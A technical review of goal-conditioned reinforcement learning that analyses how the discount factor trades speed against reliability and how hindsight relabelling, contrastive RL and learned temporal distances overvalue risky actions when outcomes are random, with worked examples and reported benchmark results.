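In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which contrastive RL stably trained networks more than 1,000 layers deep. Losses that fit a Q-function with the Bellman equation gave no useful learning signal at that depth. One explanation they offer is that contrastive RL trains a classifier, as language models do when they predict the next word, and classification has tended to scale better than fitting numerical values.

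Zhang and colleagues' system, PRTS, is a robot policy built on a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Its goals are written instructions, such as one to put two shoes in a box. The same instruction applies to every step of a demonstration, so there is no future state to draw at a random delay. Zhang and colleagues instead give each step the weight γ^k, where k is the number of steps left in the demonstration. They set γ to 0.995, so the last step has a weight of 1, a step 100 steps earlier has 0.61, and one 300 steps earlier has 0.22.

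The model then learns to match instructions with state-action pairs in both directions. Given a state and an action, it picks the right instruction from a batch, which teaches it to distinguish tasks. Given an instruction, it picks the matching state-action pairs, with more weight on those near the end of the trajectory, which teaches it about progress. Zhang and colleagues prove that the ideal score is the logarithm of the discounted occupancy, plus a constant that depends only on the instruction.

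The proof assumes that a deterministic expert produced the demonstrations. Using the weight γ^k also assumes that the expert is certain to finish the task. The score can therefore reflect how much time is left, but not how often an action leads to failure. A risky grasp that worked in the demonstrations gets the same weight as a safe grasp with the same number of steps left.

PRTS also doesn't choose its actions by this score. It learns them by imitating demonstrations, and the contrastive loss only influences what the network represents internally. Zhang and colleagues measured this influence by training a second version without the contrastive loss and then fine-tuning both versions in the same way on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They report these success rates, in per cent:

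| Test | Without contrastive loss | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| Robot starts in a different position | 56.1 | 72.4 |
| Noisy camera images | 72.3 | 81.3 |
| Objects have swapped places | 13.8 | 24.3 |
| New instruction in a familiar scene | 20.1 | 31.5 |
| Objects look different | 84.5 | 82.3 |

The loss made little difference on tasks like those in training and helped most when the situation changed. Even with the loss, the robot failed more than two thirds of the time when it got a new instruction or the objects had swapped places.

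On a real two-armed robot, PRTS succeeded in 95.9 per cent of trials over eleven tasks, compared with 85.5 per cent for π0.5, another robot model. In a long office task, PRTS succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and π0.5 in 8. These results are weaker evidence about the effect of the contrastive loss than the simulated comparison, because the two models also differ in design and initial training data.

The main comparisons in all of these papers report success rates rather than time to goal, and a success rate alone can't show how a trained policy balances speed against reliability. The real-robot trials of PRTS had time limits of two or three minutes, and any success within the limit counted the same. Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the agent was close enough to the goal at any step. Their number of attempts before the first success measures how long training takes, not how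 fast the trained agent is. Zheng and colleagues' test with long and short paths comes closest to measuring speed, but it covers only routes on a grid.

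## How does the discount factor trade speed against reliability?

An agent that maximises a discounted probability of success will sometimes accept a lower chance of reaching its goal in return for getting there sooner, and the discount factor γ determines how much lower. Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning: Horizon-Aware Cumulative Accessibility Estimation*, illustrate the choice with a mouse that can get past a cat by a short path close to the cat or by a longer, safer one. They point out that a standard goal-conditioned agent learns only one policy for each goal, so nobody can ask it to be quicker or more careful after training.

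### Reliability times speed

Suppose that the agent can stay at the goal for good, so that the discounted occupancy equals E[γ^T], where T is the arrival time and failed runs count as 0. If p is the probability that the agent ever arrives, then

E[γ^T] = p · E[γ^T | success] + (1 − p) · 0

The objective is therefore the success probability multiplied by the average of γ^T over the successful runs. The first factor measures reliability and the second measures speed. At γ = 0.99, the second factor is 0.90 if every successful run takes 10 steps and 0.37 if every successful run takes 100.

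An agent whose only objective was to reach the goal would maximise p alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) notes that a run that first reaches the target at step k should count as 1 if only success matters, but that discounted methods, including goal-conditioned ones, count it as γ^k.

### The price of a delay

Take a plan that succeeds with probability p₁ at step T₁, and a slower plan that succeeds with probability p₂ after Δ more steps. The agent picks the slower plan only if

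p₂ · γ^(T₁ + Δ) > p₁ · γ^T₁

Dividing both sides by p₁ · γ^(T₁ + Δ) gives

p₂ / p₁ > γ^(−Δ)

T₁ has dropped out, so a delay of ten steps has the same price whether the goal is near or far. The formula gives these minimum increases in the success probability, relative to its starting value:

| γ | 1 step of delay | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 67% | 1,200% |
| 0.98 | 2.0% | 22.4% | 175% |
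| 0.99 | 1.0% | 10.6% | 65% |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 5.1% | 28% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.1% |

At γ = 0.99, a plan that works half the time loses to one that takes ten steps longer only if the slower plan works more than 55.3 per cent of the time. A plan that works more than 90.4 per cent of the time beats any plan that takes ten steps longer, even one that always works. At γ = 0.98, the value in the 2017 HER experiments, this cut-off falls to 81.7 per cent, so an agent would accept a failure rate of up to 18 per cent to save ten steps.

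The condition compares success rates, but an engineer may care more about failure rates. Cutting failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is a big improvement for most machines, but it raises the success probability by only 0.9 per cent, from 0.99 to 0.999. At γ = 0.99, that increase is too small to justify even one extra step.

Consider a robot with two routes to its goal. The risky route succeeds 80 per cent of the time and takes 10 steps. The safe route always succeeds and takes 40. Their scores are:

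| γ | Risky route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.654 | 0.446 |
| 0.99 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| 0.995 | 0.761 | 0.818 |
| 0.999 | 0.792 | 0.961 |

The scores are equal when γ³⁰ = 0.8, which gives γ ≈ 0.9926. With γ = 0.99, a perfectly trained robot fails one time in five at a task it could do every time. More training with the same γ wouldn't raise the 80 per cent success rate, though an engineer who saw that rate might conclude that it would.

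### Uncertain arrival times

The average of γ^T is usually larger than γ raised to the average of T, so the agent prefers a variable arrival time to a fixed one with the same average. Suppose γ is 0.95, one route takes either 10 or 30 steps with equal chances, and another always takes 20. The variable route scores (0.599 + 0.215) / 2 = 0.407 and the fixed one scores 0.358, so the agent chooses the variable route. It would do so even if the fixed route took 18 steps, which scores 0.397.

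The score γ^T is a convex function of the arrival step T, so it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. With γ = 0.95, arriving at step 10 instead of step 20 adds 0.240 to the score, while arriving at step 30 takes away only 0.144. Once a run is very late, further delay barely lowers the score. Discounting can therefore favour a gamble over a reliable arrival: an even chance of arriving at step 10 or step 1,000 has an expected score of 0.299, which beats certain arrival at step 24, although the gamble takes 505 steps on average.

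Economists call this preference *risk-seeking over time lotteries*, where a time lottery is a fixed prize with an uncertain date. According to *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022), it follows from any convex discount function, not only γ^T. But in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with real incentives in which almost all subjects made choices that violate this preference.

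Those subjects were choosing between dates for a prize, so the experiment doesn't show what people want from a robot. Either route can be better, depending on the deadline. If the robot has 20 steps to finish, the certain route always succeeds and the gamble fails half the time, but if it has only 15, only the gamble can succeed.

### Discount factors close to 1

Raising γ makes the agent care more about reliability. Write γ = 1 − ε. When ε is small, γ^T is roughly 1 − εT, so

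E[γ^T] ≈ p − ε · p · L

where L is the average number of steps in a successful run. As ε shrinks, the second term becomes too small to make up for any difference in p. It then matters only when two policies are equally reliable, in which case the faster one wins. The spread of arrival times enters through a still smaller term in ε², so the taste for gambles fades too. At γ = 0.99, an even chance of 10 or 30 steps is worth about as much as certain arrival at step 19.5.

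Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove an exact version for tasks with a limit of H steps and a reward of 1 for success at the end. They show that the error in this kind of approximation is at most ε² · (H − 1)(H − 2) / 2. If there are finitely many policies, then for every γ between some threshold and 1, the best policies maximise the success probability first and minimise L second. Policies that remain optimal for every γ close enough to 1 are called *Blackwell optimal*, after the mathematician who studied them in 1962.

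The threshold in the theorem depends on the task. For the robot with two routes, it is 0.9926, but it would rise to about 0.9997 if the risky route succeeded 99 per cent of the time instead of 80. No threshold below 1 works for every task, because for any γ below 1, the agent would take a shortcut that saves a single step and fails with a probability just under 1 − γ.

Other discounted rewards don't solve this problem in general. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Alur and colleagues, who showed that no translation of "reach the target" into discounted rewards preserves the best policies, or even nearly best ones, when the learner doesn't know the task's probabilities in advance. One response is to solve a series of discounted problems with γ rising towards 1. Palasamudram and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities directly, for tasks with finitely many states. They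 prove that after some point in training, every policy their method produces has the highest possible probability of success. That point depends on the same unknown probabilities, so a user can't calculate it beforehand.

Ayoub and colleagues tested the theory on language models that solve mathematics problems. The goal is a correct answer, and each word fragment, or token, of reasoning counts as a step. During training, a correct answer earned γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. A separate reward for using the right format had no discount. The results for some of the models and tests were as follows, with accuracy in per cent:

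| Model and test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |

The responses were about 21 to 37 per cent shorter, mostly with little change in accuracy. The steady accuracy is partly due to how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They considered only values at which training accuracy was at least as high as without a discount, and chose the one with the shortest responses. So the table shows that such values exist and that the reduction in length carries over to test problems, but not that every γ would preserve accuracy.

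On a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened the responses but could also reduce accuracy, as expected from the exchange rate. Discounting the whole response instead of just the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by half a point to a point. The model sometimes left out required formatting, or saved tokens by dropping zeros from large numbers.

### A queue of cars

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small driving problem that shows the trade-off when both speed and success depend on chance. A car is stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step the driver has two options:

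- **Stay in the queue.** The car advances one slot with probability 0.5, and there is no danger.
- **Overtake.** The car advances one slot with probability 0.8, but crashes with probability 0.1, which ends the attempt.

The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. Neither this paper nor Pardo and colleagues' 2017 workshop version specifies what happens in the remaining 10 per cent of overtaking attempts. The following calculation assumes that the car stays where it is, which is the natural reading.

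Let x be the average of γ^t, where t is the number of steps a driver who always stays in the queue needs to advance one slot. After one step, which costs a factor of γ, the car has either advanced or is back where it began:

x = γ · (0.5 + 0.5x), so x = 0.5γ / (1 − 0.5γ)

For a driver who always overtakes, the corresponding quantity y counts a crash as 0:

y = γ · (0.8 + 0.1y), so y = 0.8γ / (1 − 0.1γ)

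The nine slots are independent, so E[γ^T] is x⁹ for the first driver and y⁹ for the second. Setting γ to 1 gives the probability of ever reaching the exit. The two drivers compare as follows:

| Measure | Always stay | Always overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Ever reaches the exit | 1 | 0.35 |
| Average steps when successful | 18 | 10 |
| E[γ^T] at γ = 0.99 | 0.835 | 0.313 |
| E[γ^T] at γ = 0.8 | 0.026 | 0.038 |
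| Reaches the exit within 9 steps | 0.002 | 0.134 |
| Reaches the exit within 15 steps | 0.304 | 0.346 |
| Reaches the exit within 16 steps | 0.402 | 0.346 |

Staying in the queue scores higher at γ = 0.99, and overtaking scores higher at γ = 0.8. The two score the same when x = y, at γ = 6/7 (about 0.857).

The exchange rate gives nearly the same break-even discount factor. Overtaking saves eight steps on average but lowers the success probability from 1 to 0.346. If arrival times were fixed at their averages, the two options would score equally when γ⁸ = 0.346, or γ ≈ 0.876. The true break-even value is lower, at 0.857, because arrival times vary much more in the queue, with a standard deviation of 4.2 steps against 1.1 when overtaking. Between these two values of γ, the agent stays in the queue only because this variation raises its expected score.

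Values of γ below 0.9 are uncommon for tasks of this length, so most discounted agents would drive safely here. But the crash risk in the example is very high. If overtaking instead causes a crash only 1 per cent of the time and leaves the car where it is 19 per cent of the time, the break-even value of γ rises to about 0.984. An agent with γ = 0.99 still stays in the queue, but one with γ = 0.98 always overtakes and crashes on about 11 per cent of its trips.

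The comparison between x and y is the same at every slot, so a discounted agent that knows only its position does best by always overtaking or always staying in the queue, except at the break-even point. A person with a train to catch would instead wait while there was plenty of time and overtake only once it was running out. An agent can learn to do this too if it knows how many steps remain.

### Rewards of −1 per step

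Many goal-reaching agents, including those that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained with HER, receive a reward of −1 for every step before they reach the goal, instead of +1 when they reach it. Whether this changes how they trade speed against reliability depends on what happens after a failure.

Suppose first that a failed run never ends, so the agent goes on losing 1 per step. Averaging the earlier formula for the return over all runs then gives

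average return = −(1 − E[γ^T]) / (1 − γ)

This quantity increases with E[γ^T], so the two rewards rank all policies the same way, including those with random outcomes, and trade speed against reliability at the same rate.

The match breaks if a failure ends the episode and the learner counts no further losses. With γ = 0.99, a quick failure and a slower success compare like this:

| Run | −1 per step, failure ends the run | −1 per step, losses continue after failure | 1 on arrival |
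|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at step 3 | −2.97 | −100 | 0 |
| Reaches the goal at step 20 | −18.2 | −18.2 | 0.818 |

In the first column, crashing at step 3 is much better than reaching the goal at step 20. Weihing and Eivazi's simulated arm learned to crash on purpose for the same reason.

A crash that ends the episode spares the agent the −1 reward for each later step. A designer can correct for this by adding those missed penalties to the crashing step. At γ = 0.99, that step should have a reward of −100 instead of −1. A crash at step 3 then has a return of −1 − 0.99 − 0.9801 × 100 = −100, the same as if the run had continued forever. The larger the crash penalty, the less willing the agent would be to risk a crash.

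Without a discount, the return is −T, so an agent that is certain to reach the goal minimises its average arrival time and has no preference for gambles. But a run that never reaches the goal has a return of −∞. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, point out that if every policy has some chance of getting permanently stuck, every policy has an expected return of −∞, so the criterion doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones. Discounting avoids this by keeping the return from falling below −1 / (1 − γ).

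Vasan and colleagues avoid it by continuing each episode through resets, so a failure delays the agent instead of ending the episode. They also plot their learning curves without discounting, so the time limit determines how much a failure lowers the score.

Suppose that, in the two-route example, a failed attempt leaves the robot stuck until a 100-step limit, and a reset takes 20 more steps before it tries again. Each failure then takes 120 steps. With an 80 per cent success rate, the robot fails 0.25 times on average before it succeeds, so the risky route takes 0.25 × 120 + 10 = 40 steps, the same as the safe route.

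With a limit of 50 steps, the risky route would average 27.5 steps and be the better choice, but with a limit of 200 it would average 65 and be the worse one. In a task with irreversible mistakes, tuning the limit to get more accidental successes, as Vasan and colleagues recommend, would also change how much risk the trained agent takes. The calculation assumes that a reset undoes the damage, which may not be true once the robot is in use.

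### Small differences between values

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the exact value of every action. In practice, a neural network estimates these values, and when γ is close to 1, its errors can hide the small differences in value between faster and slower ways of reaching the goal.

Naderian and colleagues give an example with no randomness, in which the goal is 5 steps away and a wrong first move makes the trip 7 steps long. At γ = 0.99, the best move is worth 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 and the wrong one 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.932, a difference of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. To be certain of ranking the moves correctly, the agent has to know each value to within half that difference. Naderian and colleagues state the limit as (1 − γ²) / 2, or about 0.01 at this γ.

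A lower γ widens the gap for a goal this close, but it makes distant goals much harder. For a goal d steps away, a two-step detour changes the value by γ^d · (1 − γ²):

| γ | 5 steps or 7 | 100 steps or 102 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.112 | 0.000005 |
| 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.0073 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 |

The gap in value between reaching the goal in d steps and in d + 2 steps is widest at γ = √(d / (d + 2)). This is about 0.85 for a goal 5 steps away and 0.99 for one 100 steps away, so no single γ suits every distance. Switching to a reward of −1 per step widens the gap to about two points at γ = 0.999, but the values then range from −1,000 to 0, so a network needs the same accuracy relative to the range as it did with the sparse goal reward.

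Errors in the value estimate also affect preferences about reliability, but the effect depends on the size of the risk. At γ = 0.999, the difference between an 80 per cent chance of success and a certain one is about 0.2 in value, which is large enough to show up in a rough estimate. A two-step detour or a 0.2 per cent chance of crashing changes the value by only about 0.002, which errors in the same estimate can easily hide. The trained agent may then avoid obvious dangers but wander on its way to the goal and take small risks for no benefit.

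Errors must stay below half the gap only in the worst case, when the network overestimates one move's value and underestimates the other's. If it overestimates both by the same amount, their order doesn't change. A network may well make similar errors for similar actions, so it can often rank them correctly even when its errors exceed half the gap. Still, Naderian and colleagues report that Q-learning needs a lot of data in practice and finds routes that are longer than necessary, as one would expect from small gaps.

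### A preference or a convenience?

Whether the exchange rate is a flaw depends on why the designer chose γ. If delay makes success worth less, γ can express this, most clearly when a task might end at any moment. Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance at each step of being switched off, whatever it is doing. The random clock described earlier is then real, and E[0.99^T] is the probability that the robot reaches its goal. The robot in the earlier example would be right to take the risky route, which would succeed 72 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the safe one.

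*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) applies this interpretation to processes that must reach a target before they die out. With a discount, the controller maximises the probability that the process reaches the target before it dies out or a random clock runs out. According to the paper, a low discount factor makes the clock run out early, when the process may have had little chance to reach the target.

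On the other view, γ is a mathematical aid. Pardo and colleagues note that a discount keeps the return finite when a task has no time limit. They add that tasks with a time limit don't need a discount, although people commonly keep γ below 1 anyway to give more weight to short-term rewards.

A discount also helps rule out incorrect solutions to the Bellman equation. If an agent can only move back and forth between two rooms, neither of which contains the goal, the correct value of each room is 0. Without a discount, the equation requires only that the two values be equal, so both could be 1, which would mean that success is certain. With γ = 0.99, each room's value must be 0.99 times the other's, so both must be 0. Palasamudram and colleagues, who work without a discount, have to find such loops and merge each one into a single state.

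With a discount, the ordinary Bellman update is also a *contraction*. If two sets of estimates differ by at most some amount, then after one update they differ by at most γ times that amount, so repeated updates lead to the same answer from any starting point. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces γ because its update for reaching a target while avoiding danger may not be a contraction without it. The paper then interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues.

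These technical reasons explain why γ should be below 1, but not why it should be 0.98 rather than 0.999. In the 2017 robot experiments, γ was 0.98, but the success test checked only where the object was at the end of the 50 steps. Arriving at step 5 and staying counted the same as arriving at step 45, yet the Q-value of the first outcome was more than twice as high, because 0.98⁴⁰ is about 0.45. If speed didn't matter beyond meeting the 50-step limit, the training objective favoured earlier arrival even though the designers' test did not.

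The trade-off also depends on how often the controller acts. Suppose a robot picks ten actions per second with γ = 0.99. A plan that takes one second longer then needs a success probability 10.6 per cent higher to match the faster plan. If an engineer doubles the control rate and leaves γ alone, the slower plan needs a success probability 22.3 per cent higher. To keep the requirement at 10.6 per cent, the engineer would have to raise γ to √0.99, or about 0.995. The same change in γ is enough to reverse the choice in the two-route example if the number of steps stays the same.

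## Does relabelling overvalue risky actions when outcomes are random?

An agent with a discount factor below 1 accepts some risk to save time, even if all its Q-values are correct. Relabelling can make it accept much more, because the replayed data for a goal contain too many of the attempts that happened to reach it. If a random event can stop a robot from reaching g, HER picks g as a replay goal only in the attempts where the event didn't happen. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a survivorship bias. It is usually called *hindsight bias*, which in psychology is the tendency of people who know how an event turned out to overestimate how likely that outcome was beforehand (Fischhoff, 1975).

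### A gamble with a trap

Suppose that every episode has the same goal g. The agent can gamble, which takes it to g in one step with probability p and otherwise drops it into a trap. It stays wherever it lands. HER stores each step once with the original goal and k times with goals that the attempt went on to reach. With p = 0.8 and k = 4, 100 gambles leave these copies in the replay buffer:

| Outcome | Gambles | Copies with the original goal g | Relabelled copies |
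|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches g | 80 | 80 | 320, all with goal g |
| Falls into the trap | 20 | 20 | 80, all with the trap as goal |

All 400 copies of the successful gambles have the goal g, but only 20 copies of the failed ones do. The Q-function for g therefore learns from 420 copies, of which 95.2 per cent are successes. In general,

estimated success = p(1 + k) / (1 + pk)

Relabelling multiplies the odds of success by 1 + k, which here raises them from 4:1 to 20:1. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

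Suppose there is also a safe route that always reaches g in ten steps. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 0.904. The gamble is worth 0.8 if we ignore the discount for its single step, so the agent should take the safe route. But the agent values the gamble at 0.952, so it takes the gamble instead. The safe route's value isn't inflated because it has no failures to leave out.

The next table gives the success rate above which the agent prefers the gamble to the safe route:

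| γ | Correct Q-values | HER, k = 4 | HER, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 81.7% | 47.2% | 33.2% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 95.2% | 91.7% |

Raising γ still makes the agent more careful, but it doesn't remove the bias. At γ = 0.999, an agent with correct values would accept a failure rate of up to 1 per cent to save ten steps, while an agent trained with relabelling at k = 4 would accept up to 4.8 per cent.

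Training on many goals makes the bias worse. Suppose the agent pursues g in only a share q of episodes and gambles equally often whatever its goal. A failed gamble counts against g only if the agent was pursuing g, while HER relabels every successful gamble with g. The estimate becomes p(q + k) / (q + pk), which is 0.994 when q = 0.1.

### When relabelling is unbiased

The earlier argument for relabelling was that a recorded next state is a valid sample for any goal. This holds only if the choice of goal doesn't depend on that state, but HER's replay goals carry information about how the step turned out, unless the action had only one possible outcome.

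Blier and Ollivier proved that HER is an unbiased form of Q-learning if outcomes are deterministic, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent sometimes tries every action. If there are also finitely many states, the correct Q-function is the only one at which HER's updates average to zero. They use the reachability condition to ensure that the data cover every combination of state, action and goal. A deterministic task with dead ends may therefore have gaps in its data, but it doesn't have this bias towards lucky outcomes.

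One counterexample for random outcomes takes any task with finitely many states and adds an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. HER always overestimates the value of this action. For example, with 100 states, equally common goals, k = 4 and an agent that tries the action equally often for each goal, the action reaches a given goal g 1 per cent of the time but succeeds in 80.2 per cent of the copies labelled with g.

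Blier and Ollivier also developed alternatives, including δ-DQN, a version of deep Q-learning. For each recorded step, it raises the estimate for the goal the agent's current state satisfies. It then draws another goal independently of the attempt and moves that goal's estimate towards γ times the best estimate from the next state. Because the second goal doesn't depend on the outcome, the method gives failures their proper weight. Its estimates are densities rather than probabilities.

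The test used a noisy, continuous version of the bit-flipping task, in which the agent adjusts several coordinates one at a time. With four coordinates and the freeze action, HER failed, while δ-DQN and a goal-conditioned learner without relabelling both succeeded. Without the freeze action, HER learned fastest, so a little randomness didn't harm it much.

The unbiased methods failed on other tasks where HER succeeded. They stopped learning above 15 coordinates and never learned to push a cube with a simulated robot arm, even though the arm often pushed the cube by accident and so gave the agent plenty of relevant experience. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the methods struggle because the network has to represent values that are very high near the goal and very low elsewhere, and because goals drawn at random are often unrelated to the current state, which makes the updates noisy.

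### Giving failures their weight back

Schramm and colleagues kept HER's replay goals and corrected the bias with weights. Weighting requires at least some failures in the data for each goal. If all the copies labelled with g came from relabelling, there would be no recorded failures of the gamble to weight. Their method, USHER, therefore also uses goals drawn at random, independently of the outcome.

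Let P(g | s, a) be the chance that HER will pick g as the replay goal, judged before the outcome of the action, and P(g | s′) the same chance once the next state is known. If a share α of the data for g comes from random goals, the weight for each step is

weight = P(g | s, a) / [ α · P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) · P(g | s′) ]

For the gamble, P(g | s, a) is 0.8, and P(g | s′) is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. With α = 0.5, the weights work out as follows:

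| Outcome | True share | Share in the data for g | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches g | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| Falls into the trap | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

In practice, a neural network has to estimate these chances from the data. USHER trains it to predict which goals the agent will reach, a form of Dayan's successor representation. Its Q-function also takes two goals, one that the policy pursues and one that determines the reward, so it can estimate the return that a policy pursuing one goal would earn for another. These additions require about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER.

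Large weights make learning unstable, so Schramm and colleagues cap them. They got the best performance with weights between roughly 0.77 and 1.3. In the example, this range would cut the failures' weight from 2 to 1.3 and raise the estimated success rate to about 0.86, so some of the bias would remain.

The simplest test was a grid with a long safe path and a short path over a square that stops the robot 75 per cent of the time. HER chose the short path, while USHER and ordinary Q-learning chose the long one. With k = 8, as in this test, the formula for the single-goal case turns a 25 per cent chance of getting through into 75 per cent. In another test, where a simulated car had to pass a traffic light, HER learned to run the red light and USHER learned to wait.

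Schramm and colleagues report these success rates on two other tasks:

| Task | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Throw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind | 55% | 75% |
| Drive to a goal when an obstacle may block the short path, in simulation | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| The same driving task on a physical robot | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On the driving task, the HER agent kept ramming the obstacle when the path was blocked, while the USHER agent hit it once and drove around it. The simulated results are stronger evidence than those from the physical robot, because the robot replayed actions computed in simulation and a difference of two successes in ten could easily be chance.

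The throwing task is also outside USHER's theory, which assumes that the agent observes everything that affects the outcome. The agent couldn't observe the wind, which stayed the same throughout an episode. USHER underestimated its own returns on this task but still did better than HER.

### Corrections for a different problem

Some papers, including *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018), use "hindsight bias" to mean that the agent would have acted differently if it had been pursuing the replay goal. As a remedy, *ARCHER* raises rewards on relabelled steps above those on original ones, for example by halving the penalty of −1. Agents trained this way learned faster than with ordinary HER on two simulated tasks, moving an arm's tip to a target and flicking a spinner into position, though HER sometimes caught up.

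That doesn't stop relabelling from overvaluing risky actions. In the earlier example, with a reward of 1 on arrival, doubling the reward on relabelled steps multiplies the estimated values of both the gamble and the safe route by 1.8, so the gamble still looks better.

A mismatch between the recorded actions and the current policy does matter for learners that add up rewards over several recorded steps before using an estimate. They assume the current policy would take all the recorded actions, including any detours. Schramm and colleagues note that MHER, a 2021 method for multi-step relabelling, addresses this error but not the overvaluing of luck. They also dispute BHER, another 2021 correction, because its derivation assumes that the next state is independent of the replay goal. This assumption is false whenever outcomes are random and the replay goal is taken from later in the same attempt.

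### Copying what worked

Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), a method by Ghosh and colleagues, doesn't use a Q-function. It trains the policy to repeat a recorded action when the goal is a state that the same attempt later reached. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that GCSL uses relabelled attempts only as positive examples. Missing the original goal, even by a long way, doesn't count against the agent's actions. The paper's method, GCSL-NF, adds negative feedback for these misses.

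The policy therefore learns which actions came before successes, not how often each action succeeds. Suppose the recorded agent gambles in 90 of 100 attempts and takes the safe route in the other 10, and that 72 gambles and all 10 safe trips reach g. A policy that imitates these 82 successful attempts gambles 88 per cent of the time, even though the safe route never fails. Its choices here depend much more on how often the recorded agent tried each action than on how reliable each action is.

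Repeated training can reduce the problem. If the agent always pursues g and trains only on attempts by its latest policy, each round multiplies the odds of gambling by 0.8, so after about ten rounds it takes the two routes equally often. This requires new attempts each round, so it can't be done with a fixed set of recordings. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *GTRL* that methods of this kind fail under randomness unless they condition on something that luck doesn't determine. For example, a policy could imitate actions with a high average success rate instead of those that happened to succeed, but it would need to estimate that rate.

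### Does contrastive RL have the same problem?

Contrastive RL also takes goals from later in the same attempt, but it treats a failed gamble as a positive example for the trap, which lowers g's share of the gamble's futures. After 100 gambles, g makes up 80 per cent of these futures and the trap 20 per cent. An ideal critic therefore has no bias towards lucky outcomes and ranks the gamble, at 0.8, below the safe route, at 0.904.

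The critic can still score the gamble higher because, as in the two-door example, it averages over attempts at different goals. Suppose that only half of the recorded attempts that started on the safe route had g as their goal, and the rest turned off before reaching it. The safe route's average occupancy falls to 0.452. The gamble's stays at 0.8 because it leads to the same places whatever the agent's goal is. The critic now scores the gamble higher, although it has predicted the recorded futures correctly. The filtering step in the theory of contrastive RL would limit this error, but the main experiments omit it.

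Recursive classification avoids both problems in principle. It draws g independently of the outcome and predicts what the policy for g would do next.

One benchmark for learning from recordings includes a maze with random outcomes. *OGBench* has a "teleport" maze with black holes that send the agent to a random exit. As *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) explains, one of the exits is a dead end, so entering a black hole is risky. *OGBench* (2024) reports these success rates, in per cent, for a simulated four-legged robot on one test task per row:

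| Maze and recordings | Imitation | GCIVL | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, long trips | 65 | 49 | 94 | 91 |
| Teleport maze, long trips | 22 | 36 | 35 | 47 |
| Teleport maze, short trips | 34 | 36 | 25 | 23 |
| Teleport maze, exploration | 4 | 48 | 4 | 47 |

Quasimetric RL, which learns a distance to the goal, has a much lower success rate on long trips in the teleport maze than in the large maze. Contrastive RL does better than Quasimetric RL in the teleport maze, but not when the recordings contain only short trips that the agent has to combine.

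GCIVL is a variant of Q-learning that values a state by its better recorded next states, without checking whether the agent's choice or luck led to them. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes this as optimistically biased when outcomes are random, but effective in practice. The last two rows fit that description. A method with a known bias can still rank above methods whose other weaknesses, such as an inability to combine recordings, hurt performance more.

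The mazes also differ in layout, so the table can't isolate the effect of randomness. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison of five versions of the teleport maze, which have the same walls and exits but between zero and four active black holes.

### Learned distances under randomness

Many recent methods learn a *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps from a state to a goal. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so a learner can combine the distances of short trips to estimate the distance of a long one. *Transitive RL* (2025) uses this to learn values for distant goals by joining two shorter segments at a waypoint. Under ideal conditions, it needs about ten rounds of updates instead of 1,000 to learn the value of a goal 1,000 steps away. The method assumes deterministic outcomes, as does much of the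 work it builds on.

Chowdhury and colleagues show what goes wrong without this assumption. Suppose a teleporter leads to A or B with equal chances. From A the goal is one step away, and from B it is ten. At γ = 0.99, the correct value of the starting state is

½ · 0.99² + ½ · 0.99¹¹ = 0.938

which corresponds to a distance of 6.4 steps. Joining recorded segments gives 0.980, or 2 steps, as if the agent could choose to land at A. They proved that the rule always converges to the value of the luckiest possible route, and more data doesn't correct this. The error can be worse than HER's. For the gamble with the trap, the rule would give a value of 0.99 whatever the chance of success, as long as the data contained a single success.

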